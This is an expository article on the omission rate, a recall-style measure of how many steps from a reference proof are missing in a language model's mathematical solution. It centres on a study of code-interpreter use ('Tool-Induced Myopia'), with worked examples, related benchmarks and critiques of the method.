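# Measuring omitted reasoning steps in mathematical solutions against a reference proof

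## How the omission rate is computed

The omission rate measures how much of a trusted mathematical solution is missing from a language model's solution to the same problem. A grader splits the trusted solution into small logical steps, looks for each one in the model's solution, and divides the number it doesn't find by the total. The rate is 0% if the model's solution contains every step, and close to 100% if it gives only a final number.

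Researchers want to measure omitted steps because a solution can reach the right answer through an unsound argument. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare their models, check only the final answer, since a program can easily compare two numbers. This is adequate when people need only the number. A student who wants to learn the method also needs a sound argument, and so does a mathematician who wants to rely on the result, because the argument is the only evidence for an answer that nobody knows beforehand.

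Opinions differ on what a high omission rate means, and the answer depends largely on how the rate is computed. A high rate can indicate that a model reached the right answer with little reasoning. The rate also rises when a model writes a short proof for a reader who can fill in the easy steps, or when it proves the result by a different method.

### What other grading methods overlook

Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) introduced the measure as Miss Rate in *From Proof to Program*. They wanted to know whether models were using program output in place of argument when they had access to a code interpreter, which lets them write and run Python programs while working on a problem.

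One problem in their study is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, began with algebra and solved three of the possible pairings. It then switched to a script that tried all 15 pairings for each starting number up to some bound. It reported three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and remarked that the search strongly suggested there were no others. All three sets are right, so a grader checking only the final answer would give full marks. But the solution doesn't explain why no larger starting number works. It could have done so in one line by stating that, for every starting number above 6, any two of the products add up to more than the third.

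A process reward model scores the correctness of each step a solution states, rather than only its final answer. Bayat and colleagues used one trained on roughly 800,000 annotated steps. Such a model can detect a false identity or an arithmetic slip, but it is poorly placed to detect a missing step because it scores only the steps that are stated. If the hardest step is deleted from a proof, the remaining statements may all still be true. A good reward model could give a low score to a statement that no longer follows from the one before it, and sometimes this happens. Bayat and colleagues chose their problem cases partly because the reward model had flagged an error in them. They argue, however, that the model does not assess the solution as a whole, and so may pass a text that gives program output in place of a derivation.

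A grader needs to know which steps a solution should contain to identify the missing ones. For the omission rate, those steps come from a reference solution.

### Definition and formula

A *gold solution* is the trusted reference solution against which a grader compares a model's answer, and the model's answer is the *candidate solution*. An *atomic step* is the smallest self-contained claim or transformation that advances the gold solution. A *judge* is a language model that grades a solution or, in this case, decides whether a given step is present in it. In these terms:

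omission rate = (number of gold steps absent from the candidate) ÷ (number of gold steps)

If the gold solution has eight atomic steps and the candidate contains six of them, the omission rate is 2/8, or 25%. The *step coverage* is one minus the omission rate, here 75%.

The denominator comes only from the gold solution, so extra material in the candidate does not change the omission rate. A model could add ten false statements to a complete proof and still score 0%. Every step has equal weight, whether it contains the key idea or a passing remark. The order of the steps also has no effect, so a candidate that contains them all would score 0% even if their arrangement made the argument circular.

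Bayat and colleagues apply the formula to PyMath, a collection of 1,679 competition problems with step-by-step reference solutions. They drew the problems from the American AIME examination and three larger collections, keeping those for which a judge found Python code helpful but not sufficient, and set 1,000 aside for evaluation. They compute the rate only on solutions with a correct final answer, so that it measures differences between solutions that are all correct by that standard. In these solutions, the seven models they tested omit 39% to 57% of the gold steps on average. They acknowledge that the measure may penalise a solution too heavily when the reference does not cover every valid line of reasoning.

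### The judging prompt

The study uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. It receives a problem, a candidate solution and a gold solution, with instructions to act as an expert mathematician and identify the logical steps in the gold solution that are missing from the candidate. The task has three stages.

The judge first splits the gold solution into an ordered list of atomic steps, numbered from 1. No person has split the solution beforehand, so the judge must use the definition of an atomic step to decide whether, for example, "expand and simplify" is one step or two.

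Next it goes through the list and decides whether the reasoning in each gold step appears in the candidate. A step counts as present if the candidate makes the identical deduction or gives an equivalent justification, even in different words. It is less clear what counts as equivalent. The instruction applies to one gold step at a time, and a candidate that proves the theorem by another method may contain nothing equivalent to step 3 or step 4, even if it is good as a whole.

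Finally, the judge returns the missing steps as JSON, a text format that programs can read. The output is a single list, "missing_steps", in which each entry gives the number of a gold step and a one-line summary of it.

That list supplies the numerator of the formula but not the denominator. If the judge returns three missing steps, the rate is 50% for a gold solution with six steps and 19% for one with sixteen. The total has to come from elsewhere, such as a second request for the full list, and that list must be the same one the judge used to find the missing steps. List length can also affect comparisons between runs. Bayat and colleagues compare a *base run*, in which a model solves a problem without the code interpreter, with a *tool run', in which the same model solves it with one. Since the judge parses the gold solution each time it grades a candidate, the two runs may be graded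 against lists of different lengths. Other groups fix the list before grading starts. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) mark just three essential steps per olympiad problem, and human medalists agreed with 140 of 150 automated verdicts.

The output format also affects which of the judge's mistakes a person can find afterwards. A judge can report a step as missing when the candidate contains it in other words (a *false absence*), or credit a step that the candidate does not contain (a *false presence*). A reader can check a false absence against the candidate because it appears in the list, but a false presence leaves no entry to check. Anyone auditing the output alone will therefore tend to find errors that make the model look worse than it is and miss those that make it look better.

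### A worked example

Take the statement that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. With n = 4, for example, n³ − n is 60, which is 6 × 10. A standard proof has six atomic steps:

1. n³ − n factors into (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. These factors are three consecutive integers.
3. At least one of them is even.
4. One of them is a multiple of 3.
5. 2 and 3 are coprime, meaning that they have no common factor above 1.
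6. Therefore 6 divides the product.

Now consider four candidates.

Candidate A gives the whole proof in different words. The expression is the product of n − 1, n and n + 1. These are consecutive integers, so two divides at least one of them and three divides exactly one. Since two and three have no common factor, six divides the product. All six gold steps are present, so the omission rate is 0%.

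Candidate B is a single sentence: "n³ − n is a product of three consecutive integers, so 6 divides it." Steps 1, 2 and 6 are present, if the judge accepts that the sentence presupposes the factorisation. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are absent, so the omission rate is 3/6, or 50%. This is a *terse proof*, a valid proof that leaves some easy inferences to the reader, and few mathematicians would ask for more detail.

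Candidate C uses the fact that the remainder of n³ − n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of n, so six cases are enough. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the expression equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. This proves the result for every integer, but the proof doesn't factor the expression or mention consecutive integers, evenness or coprimality. It shares only the conclusion with the gold solution, so its omission rate is 5/6, or 83%.

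Candidate D runs a program that tests every n from 1 to 10,000, finds no exception, and concludes that 6 always divides n³ − n. This test is worthless as a proof of the general statement because a pattern can hold for many values and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but equals 41 × 41 at n = 40. Candidate D also shares only the conclusion with the gold solution and scores 83%.

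| Candidate | Gold steps present | Gold steps absent | Omission rate | Valid proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full proof, reworded | 1 to 6 | none | 0% | Yes |
| B: one-sentence proof | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 50% | Yes |
| C: all six remainders | 6 | 1 to 5 | 83% | Yes |
| D: computer check to 10,000 | 6 | 1 to 5 | 83% | No |

In these scores, step 6 counts as present whenever the candidate states the conclusion. A stricter judge might require the candidate to deduce divisibility by 6 from divisibility by 2 and by 3. B's omission rate would then rise to 67%, and C's and D's, still tied, would rise to 100%.

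C and D tie because the one remark that separates them is not among the gold steps. The first six values that D tests cover the same six remainders as C. If D also stated that the remainder of n³ − n depends only on the remainder of n, it would be a valid proof with 9,994 superfluous checks. However accurate the judge, it would count the same number of gold steps with or without that statement.

### Where the ratio comes from

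Step coverage is a form of what information scientists call *recall*, the share of the expected items that are present. A related measure, *precision*, is the share of the given items that are correct. Bayat and colleagues took the idea from research on the factuality of long answers, where the items are facts.

Much of that research had concentrated on precision, usually by breaking an answer into separate claims and looking each one up. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this leaves out. A model was asked why English is not the official language of the United States, although official documents are in English. It replied that English is the language most people use but that no federal law makes it official. Every fact was correct, so its precision was 100%, but it gave no reason and its recall was 34%. An earlier measure, F1@K, had included a kind of recall,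 but it compared the number of correct facts with a constant K that was the same for every question. Liu and colleagues instead compiled a set of reference facts for each of 1,096 questions and defined recall as the proportion of these that an answer covers.

Recall of this kind can depend heavily on whose answers supply the reference facts. Liu and colleagues took these facts from four language models' answers for one group of questions, and from well-rated human answers on Reddit for another. OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts in the first group and 17% in the second, while its precision fell only from 85% to 81%. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the questions differ and GPT-4o's own answers had contributed to the first reference set. But recall fell steeply for all twelve models tested, most of which had contributed nothing to the references.

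Two benchmarks from 2025 carried recall over to steps of reasoning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, test models that take images as well as text. For 837 reasoning questions, annotators wrote down the key steps, defined as those that a solver must take to reach the correct answer, and reduced each to its simplest form. Some key steps describe a relevant part of the image and others state an inference. Where a problem has several solutions, the annotators had to supply every method. Recall is then:

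recall = (key steps of the method found in the response) ÷ (all key steps of the method)

taken for whichever method fits the response best. In one of their worked cases, a problem about similar triangles, a response contains four of five key steps and so has a recall of 4/5, which is an omission rate of 20%.

Taking the best-fitting method would lower candidate C's omission rate to 0% if an annotator had listed the remainder argument as a second method, because C matches that argument in full. D would still lack the step that makes six cases sufficient. This approach works only for methods that an annotator has thought of.

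The matching rule in *MME-CoT* is stricter than that of Bayat and colleagues because all details, including specific values, must agree, but looser because a key step can either match the response exactly or follow directly from something in it. If three integers are consecutive, it follows directly that one of them is even, so a judge using this rule could credit candidate B with steps that it never states. The same sentence might score 50% under one prompt and much less under the other.

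Li, Chang and Wu (2025), in *THINK-Bench*, adapted the scheme for 1,375 text questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define a key step as an essential logical component that a solver cannot omit, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write the reference steps and then judge the responses. Their two formulas are:

recall = (reference steps that the response covers) ÷ (all reference steps)

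precision = (response steps that match a reference step) ÷ (all response steps)

A reference step counts as matched if it appears exactly or if the response clearly expresses the same reasoning in different words, provided the numbers and equations agree. The judge must mark every reference step as matched or unmatched. This removes the difficulty with the denominator, and it records steps wrongly marked as present as well as those wrongly marked as absent. Recall in the *THINK-Bench* tests ranged from 47% for a small model to 86% for the best, so omission rates ranged from 53% down to 14%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Bayat and colleagues, since the problems, the judges and the size of the steps all differ. The average question in *THINK-Bench* has 9.7 reference steps, against about 4.6 in *MME-CoT*, so a single omission lowers recall by roughly 10 percentage points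 in the first benchmark and 22 in the second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every valid approach, and that their scores may be too low for a model that uses one they missed.

Both benchmarks report precision alongside recall, which matters for candidates C and D. Jiang and colleagues count a response step as correct if it matches a key step or is logically valid in its own right. By that test, every line of C passes, and D's inference from 10,000 cases to all integers fails. Li and colleagues' printed formula credits only steps that match the reference, which would again put C at a disadvantage, although their prompt gives the judge a separate label, "Reasonable", for valid steps outside the reference. Precision cannot replace recall, because a response consisting of one true but trivial line has perfect precision.

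Step recall and step precision are sometimes closely correlated. *Sci-Rho* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) computes both on school-level science problems with figures, using reference steps that experts had written into the problem templates, and reports a correlation of 0.96. On such material, recall adds little information beyond precision. School exercises of this type probably allow fewer alternative methods than an olympiad proof does, so the agreement may not extend to harder mathematics.

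Clinical benchmarks use the same ratio. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computes recall by dividing the number of a clinician's diagnostic reasons that appear in a model's reasoning by the number of reasons in the published case report, then averages the result over cases. DeepSeek-R1's average recall was 64%. A physician checked 89 of the judge's individual verdicts and agreed with 84. Wu, Wu and colleagues deliberately left out precision because a case report need not contain every good reason for a diagnosis. They also found that models with longer reasoning traces had higher recall, with a correlation of 0.79, as one might expect, since extra text cannot lower the ratio.

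## The view that missing steps reveal weakened reasoning

Bayat and colleagues argue that a model with a code interpreter often uses a program to search for an answer it should derive, and that this weakens its written argument. They call this failure *Tool-Induced Myopia* because the model's reasoning narrows to what the tool can compute. On this view, when a gold step appears in the base run but not in the tool run, the model has used a program in place of an argument at that step.

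One of their examples concerns a "lame king", a chess piece that moves like a king but never within its own column. It starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board, and the problem asks for the most squares it can visit without repeating one. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 43. Its solution starts with the useful fact that every move changes the column by one. It then derives an inequality showing that a full tour needs at least 7 moves, which doesn't help find a maximum, and asserts that a sharper count gives 42 moves. As evidence that such a path exists, it mentions a computer search or an easy drawing. The solution omits a short argument for the upper bound. Because every move changes the column by one, the king alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns contain 21 squares, so a path can include at most 21 squares from even columns and 22 from odd ones, for a total of 43.

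By this definition, a model may use code to evaluate a determinant or find a root numerically, as long as it also gives the derivation. Some models use the interpreter mainly to check their work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking running Python to verify conclusions it had already reached. The presence of code in a solution is therefore weak evidence of failure, and Bayat and colleagues instead compared each model's solutions with and without the interpreter.

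### PyMath and the seven models

To build PyMath, Bayat and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 3,472 competition problems by whether Python is useful and whether Python alone is enough. Of the 1,679 problems they kept, 1,448 come from Omni-MATH, which has difficulty ratings from 1 to 10. They took only Omni-MATH problems rated 5 or higher. They used the 679 problems outside the evaluation set for training and development.

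Two of the researchers labelled 40 problems to check the sorting. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had placed in the desired category. So perhaps a quarter of PyMath is a poor fit, which would dilute any effect of the interpreter. But because the collection was chosen to bring out a failure, it can't show how common the failure is in ordinary use.

The seven models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all date from 2025 or shortly before. Running code was optional for each model. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, but GPT-4.1 did so on only 25.9%, GPT-4.1-mini on 16.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 14.3%.

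Besides the omission rate, the study reports the share of problems with a correct final answer, the process reward model's score, and the results of a pairwise comparison. In the comparison, GPT-5 reads the base and tool solutions to the same problem and scores each from 0 to 5 for the severity of its errors in logic, assumptions, strategy, and algebra or arithmetic. The solution with the lower average wins, and if they tie, the one with clearer reasoning wins.

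When Tool-Induced Myopia occurs, Bayat and colleagues expect the tool run to get at least as many answers right as the run without tools, but to omit more steps, lose more comparisons and receive a lower score from the reward model.

### Results by model

In this table, arrows run from the base run to the tool run.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Omission rate (%) | Rise in omission rate (points) | Comparisons won by tool run (%) | Reward model score (%) |
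|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 4.2 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 1.8 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 2.1 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 2.4 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 0.7 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
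| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 1.9 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 2.6 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

The averages here come from the seven rows. The paper gives a slightly lower average omission rate for the base runs, 45.9%, which does not match its figures for the individual models.

The omission rate rises for all seven models. If a rise and a fall were equally likely for each model, all seven would change in the same direction only once in 64 times, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the rises are small, averaging 2.6 points, or about one more missing step in every four solutions when the gold solution has ten steps. The base runs already omit 46.2% of the gold steps, so the interpreter doesn't account for most of the missing steps.

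Some of the individual rises could also be noise, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. If the omission rates of single solutions had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible, the difference between two groups of 300 solutions would have a standard error of about 2 points. GPT-5's rise of 5.0 points, based on about 700 solutions in each run, would be well outside that error, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise of 0.7 points would be too small to distinguish from noise on its own.

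Agreement among the models is weaker evidence against a bias that affects all of them, since the same judge assessed them on the same problems against the same gold solutions. For example, the judge's instructions do not specify whether a program and its output count as part of a solution's reasoning. If the gold solution adds up a series by hand and the tool run has a program do it, GPT-5 could mark that step as missing, even though Bayat and colleagues accept this use of code. Such verdicts would raise the omission rate of tool runs for every model even if no part of the argument were missing.

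The full expected pattern appears in only three models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1-mini comes close, but got slightly fewer answers right with the interpreter. The reward model preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash's run with the interpreter, and o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 won more comparisons with the interpreter than without it.

### The number of tool calls

If the interpreter displaces reasoning, solutions that rely on it more should omit more steps. Bayat and colleagues grouped the tool-run solutions by how many times the model had run code (0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more). In most models, as the number of code runs increased, the omission rate rose, the reward model's score fell, and the base run won more of the comparisons. The last group contained few solutions and sometimes broke the trend.

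They take this as evidence that heavier use of the tool makes reasoning worse. But a model is also likely to run more programs on harder problems, where it may omit more of the gold steps for other reasons. The pairwise comparisons are more persuasive than the omission rates here because both solutions address the same problem. Even so, twelve tool calls may mean that the model pursued a wrong approach in that run, while the base run happened to find the right idea early.

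Comparing models shows no such relationship. Claude Opus 4 ran code on nearly every problem, and its omission rate rose by 1.9 points. GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only about one problem in six, and its rate rose by 4.2 points. If the interpreter affected only the solutions in which GPT-4.1-mini used it, and the model used it as often in correct solutions as in incorrect ones, the omission rate in those solutions would have had to rise by about 26 points. That is possible, but it is also possible that merely offering an interpreter changes how a model writes, or that part of the rise is noise.

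Bayat and colleagues also considered whether complicated programs explained the omissions. They measured the average number of lines in each block of code and its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program. Neither correlated with the omission rate to a statistically significant degree in any model. The coefficients ranged from −0.09 to 0.22 for length and from −0.03 to 0.26 for complexity.

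This result fits their account, since a brute-force search that replaces a proof may take three lines and a legitimate calculation may take thirty. In a sample of 60 solutions, however, a correlation of 0.26 would be significant at the 5% level, so at least one of the coefficients must come from a smaller sample. The result is not strong evidence, because a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in so few solutions.

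### The two runs solve different problems

A more serious difficulty is that the omission rate covers only correct solutions. o4-mini solved 451 of the 1,000 problems without the interpreter and 644 with it. The additional problems are probably harder than the ones it could solve unaided. If models omit more steps on harder problems, o4-mini's average omission rate would rise even if the interpreter had no effect on how many steps it omitted on any particular problem.

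The paper describes no adjustment for this. Megagon Labs, the researchers' laboratory, released code with the study under the name *TIM*. According to its instructions, the command that computes the omission rate reads one run's results and uses that run's correct solutions. Only the command for pairwise comparison reads both runs. Bayat and colleagues explicitly restrict an analysis of error types to problems that both runs solved, but they state no such restriction for the omission rate.

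Arguments are likely to be weaker on harder problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a panel of language models to look for solutions that replace an essential step with search or guesswork. Among the strongest current models, they found these shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 16.1% of solutions to competition problems and 26.3% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A tool run that reaches harder problems would therefore tend to contain more shortcuts, regardless of the tool's own effect on reasoning.

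The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much this could explain. Suppose that o4-mini's tool run solved the same 451 problems as its base run, omitted the same 45.5% of steps on them, and solved 193 more. The additional solutions would need to omit an average of 52.5% of steps, only seven points more than the others, to bring the overall rate up to 47.6%. For Claude Opus 4, which solved 125 more problems with the interpreter, the same calculation gives 57%, about six points above its base rate. Modest differences in difficulty could therefore account for the whole rise in both models.

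Newly solved problems can't account for GPT-5's rise in the same way. Its tool run solved only 44 more problems, and the omission rate on those would have to exceed 100% to produce the rise. The two solved sets could differ by more than 44 problems, because the tool run may also have failed on problems that the base run solved. But if GPT-5 omitted 60% of the steps on its newly solved problems, it would have had to gain about 170 problems and lose about 126 to produce the rise. GPT-4.1-mini solved fewer problems with the interpreter than without it, and its omission rate still rose by 4.2 points. So the difference in solved problems may explain the result for some models, but it doesn't convincingly explain it for all seven.

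The error analysis gives some support to the claim that the interpreter weakens arguments. GPT-5 labelled the kinds of error in solutions to the problems that both runs answered correctly. With the interpreter, faulty or unjustified logical steps were more frequent in all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, and unsupported assumptions were more frequent in six, by up to 5.8 points. These differences are again small and depend on the same judge, but harder problems cannot have caused them, because the analysis compares solutions to the same problems. Averaging the omission rate over only the problems that both runs solved would improve that measure in the same way.

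### More omissions but better solutions

Claude Opus 4 omitted slightly more steps with the interpreter than without it, yet its solutions with the interpreter won 58.6% of the comparisons, and those without it won 41.3%. Both results can hold because the comparison gives equal weight to four kinds of error. A missing step is likely to count against a solution's logic or assumptions, but it doesn't necessarily affect the scores for strategy or algebra.

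The error labels show such a difference. On the problems Claude solved in both runs, access to the interpreter increased errors of logic by 1.9 points and errors of assumption by 5.8, but reduced errors of strategy by 9.0 and errors of algebra or arithmetic by 10.3. Claude apparently left more unproved while making fewer outright mistakes. The omission rate measures only the first change, so a reader who used it to choose between Claude's solutions would often choose the worse one by GPT-5's standard.

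In their abstract, Bayat and colleagues report that models without tools win up to 41.5% more often. This figure matches the result for GPT-4.1-mini, which won 58.6% of comparisons without the interpreter and 41.4% with it. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4 won 41.9% more often with the interpreter, which is the largest advantage in either direction.

The reward model's result for Claude is the opposite, with the score dropping from 77.9% to 57.8%. But the reward model is a doubtful guide to solutions of this kind, because it scores GPT-4.1-mini highest and GPT-5 lowest, although GPT-5 solves more than twice as many problems and omits fewer steps. Bayat and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models misjudge long solutions in which the writer corrects itself. Their excerpts from Claude include one such solution, in which Claude writes a program, finds a fault, tries another approach,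 finds another fault, and eventually notices that its results for n = 2, 3 and 4 fit the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n. The false starts and the lack of a proof could each lower the score.

### The manual audit

Bayat and colleagues also read some of the solutions themselves to check for Tool-Induced Myopia. They selected tool-run solutions that had a correct answer, lost the comparison with the base run, and contained an error according to the reward model. From these they took the ten with the highest omission rates for each model. Two of the researchers examined each solution independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They found Tool-Induced Myopia in 38 of the 70 solutions (54.3%).

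The audit shows that models sometimes put a program's result in place of a derivation, and the printed examples are convincing. Weaker models often signaled the substitution with a phrase such as "one numerically finds" or "systematic checks show" just before an argument should have followed. GPT-5 tended to use no such phrase, which makes the substitution harder to spot.

But the audit cannot validate the omission rate as a measure by itself. Every solution had already failed two other tests, so the 54.3% reflects all the measures combined. The audit also had no comparison group of solutions with low omission rates. If half of those had shown the same failure, a high rate would not help identify it. A better test would draw solutions from the whole range of omission rates and hide the rates from the people reading them.

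The remaining 32 solutions had some of the highest omission rates in the study and had failed the other tests, but the researchers did not find that a program had replaced the reasoning. Some may contain ordinary mistakes, and others may be valid arguments that differ from the gold solution. The paper does not sort them into these groups, so it does not show how often a high omission rate is a false alarm.

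### Two attempts to restore the missing steps

If a model omits steps because it relies too heavily on program output, discouraging that reliance should restore the steps. Bayat and colleagues tried two ways of discouraging it in GPT-4.1.

The simpler method adds a sentence after each problem, written as though it came from the model. It tells the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The other method is *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the preferred one. The preferred answers were solutions that GPT-4.1 had written with the added sentence. To produce the rejected ones, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages of the same solutions so that they relied on program output and skipped some of the mathematics. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result.

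| GPT-4.1 | Correct answers (%) | Omission rate (%) | Comparisons won (%) | Reward model score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| Tool run | 27.0 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 85.9 |
| Tool run with added sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Tool run after preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

The added sentence lowered the omission rate by only half a point but raised the share of comparisons won by seven points. The gain in GPT-5's comparisons evidently had little to do with the number of gold steps present. The sentence also eliminated most of the correct answers that the interpreter had added.

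Preference training had a larger effect. It lowered the omission rate to 46.6%, below that of the base run, and the model kept its advantage in correct answers. This shows that developers can train a model to use an interpreter and still write out more of the argument. It is weaker evidence that the model reasons better, because the rejected answers differed from the preferred ones largely in having steps removed, so the training directly taught the model to write those steps down. Correct answers rose by only 6 in 1,000 over the untrained tool run, and the reward model's score fell.

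GPT-5 and o4-mini work through a problem privately before they answer, and OpenAI does not publish that reasoning in full. The judge can therefore find that a step is missing from the solution, but it can't tell whether the model never worked it out or only failed to include it. *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, Megagon Labs' announcement of the study, claims that access to tools can hurt a model's reasoning ability. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that some models write less complete arguments when they have an interpreter. Even if the models' reasoning is unaffected, the missing steps are a real loss to a student or mathematician reading the solution.

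### Evidence from 2026 models

Newer models are much stronger than the seven in this study, and no published work appears to have measured their omission rates with and without an interpreter. The closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They simply told the models to reason step by step and did not compare runs with and without tools, so their results can't show what effect an interpreter has.

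They also measured shortcuts, which are different from omissions. A solution counts as a shortcut if it reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step with search, guessing or a recalled formula, and so never establishes the result. A valid method that differs from the reference does not count. The language models that judge the solutions are not given a gold solution. In one shortcut, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested the odd numbers near 200,162, and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched.

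On the hardest problems, shortcuts' share of correct answers ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which Ren and colleagues included as a weaker reference. The share was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models usually took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more than Claude Opus 4.7.

Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because their judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. This reasoning holds only where shortcuts are common. If those error rates applied to every model, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were really shortcuts. Most of the stronger models fall below that level, so their figures could be too high. The judges flagged very few solutions to easy problems, however, which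 suggests false alarms are less frequent there.

The word "myopia" implies that a model could have derived the result if the tool had not distracted it. Another of their experiments bears on this claim. They instructed three strong models to avoid shortcuts on hard problems and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instruction, shortcuts fell from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, and correct answers from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and properly derived fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. This suggests that on the hard problems, the models had mostly been using shortcuts where they had no derivation. On competition mathematics, however, which is closer to PyMath, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct and properly derived solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some of the models' ability to derive results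 had gone unused.

The difficulty of comparing different sets of solved problems may be even greater with newer models. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on 329 automatically generated combinatorial problems. With access to Python, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 70.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 51.7% to 72.9%. Claude had therefore failed to solve most of the problems in its Python set when it worked without Python. An average omission rate for each run would be little evidence of how Python affected any given solution.

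There is also evidence that a strong model with tools can still write complete proofs. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The tests gave a proof full marks if it was complete and none if any step it depended on was unproved. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, both in the company's coding agent and in AutoFyn, a separate system for running models on long tasks. The systems differed in tool access, running time and several other respects, so the tests do not isolate the effect of an interpreter.

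## The view that a valid proof need not follow the reference

A theorem usually has many proofs, and a proof's validity depends only on whether each claim follows from what came before it. If a candidate proof establishes the result without some reference step, that step was unnecessary. On this view, the omission rate of a valid proof measures only how closely it resembles the reference.

A gold solution also fixes a level of detail, though nothing in mathematics determines how large a step should be. Writers spell out more or less depending on who will read the proof, so a solution for olympiad students will have more steps than the same argument for professional mathematicians.

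Bayat and colleagues concede part of this when they warn that their measure may over-penalise solutions whose line of reasoning the references do not cover. Such solutions are probably common. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues grouped published human solutions to 382 competition problems by technique, then looked for the same techniques in correct solutions by language models. On average, 24% of the models' correct solutions fell outside every human group. Many were in number theory, where models often used obscure techniques from the literature, or in geometry, where they often used coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry. The collection of human solutions was not exhaustive, but it covered more techniques than a single gold solution would. An *alternative route*, a valid proof whose intermediate claims differ from those of the gold solution, may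 therefore be more common than the 24% suggests.

A model with an interpreter can do long calculations easily, so it may well choose a more computational method than it would without one. Its solution would then omit more gold steps even if it proved everything it claimed. Alternative routes would matter less to a comparison of base and tool runs if they were equally common in both, since they would raise both omission rates by a similar amount.

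### Marking schemes that accept other methods

Some automated graders use a reference without requiring candidate proofs to follow it. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) describe ProofGrader, which uses a language model to score proofs from 0 to 7, the scale used at olympiads. In the prompt, they call the reference solution an "anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that it shows what would be enough for a proof, but other arguments may also be enough. The model must put mathematical validity first, then any constraints in the problem, then a marking scheme, and the reference solution last.

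The marking scheme divides the seven points among checkpoints, lists observations that earn no points, and sets deductions for typical mistakes. If a proof uses another valid method, the judge matches its steps to checkpoints that have the same logical role and awards those points. The judge must not deduct points for skipping a checkpoint that the other method makes unnecessary.

Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each scheme from the problem and its reference solutions. Unlike a list of atomic steps, the scheme gives steps unequal weight. It must give at least four points to the main idea and at most three to routine work, and the model is told not to split routine algebra into many small items. A scheme can also list several methods, and the judge then scores the proof by the one that earns it the most points.

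For example, the reference solution to one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad relies on a lemma that a real polynomial with two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero cannot have only real, distinct roots. It proves the lemma twice, once with Rolle's theorem, which concerns the roots of derivatives, and once with Descartes' rule, which bounds the number of real roots by counting sign changes. The marking scheme awards two points for either proof. A judge that split this reference into atomic steps would have to treat the two proofs as alternatives, or it would report missing steps in every candidate solution that gave only one.

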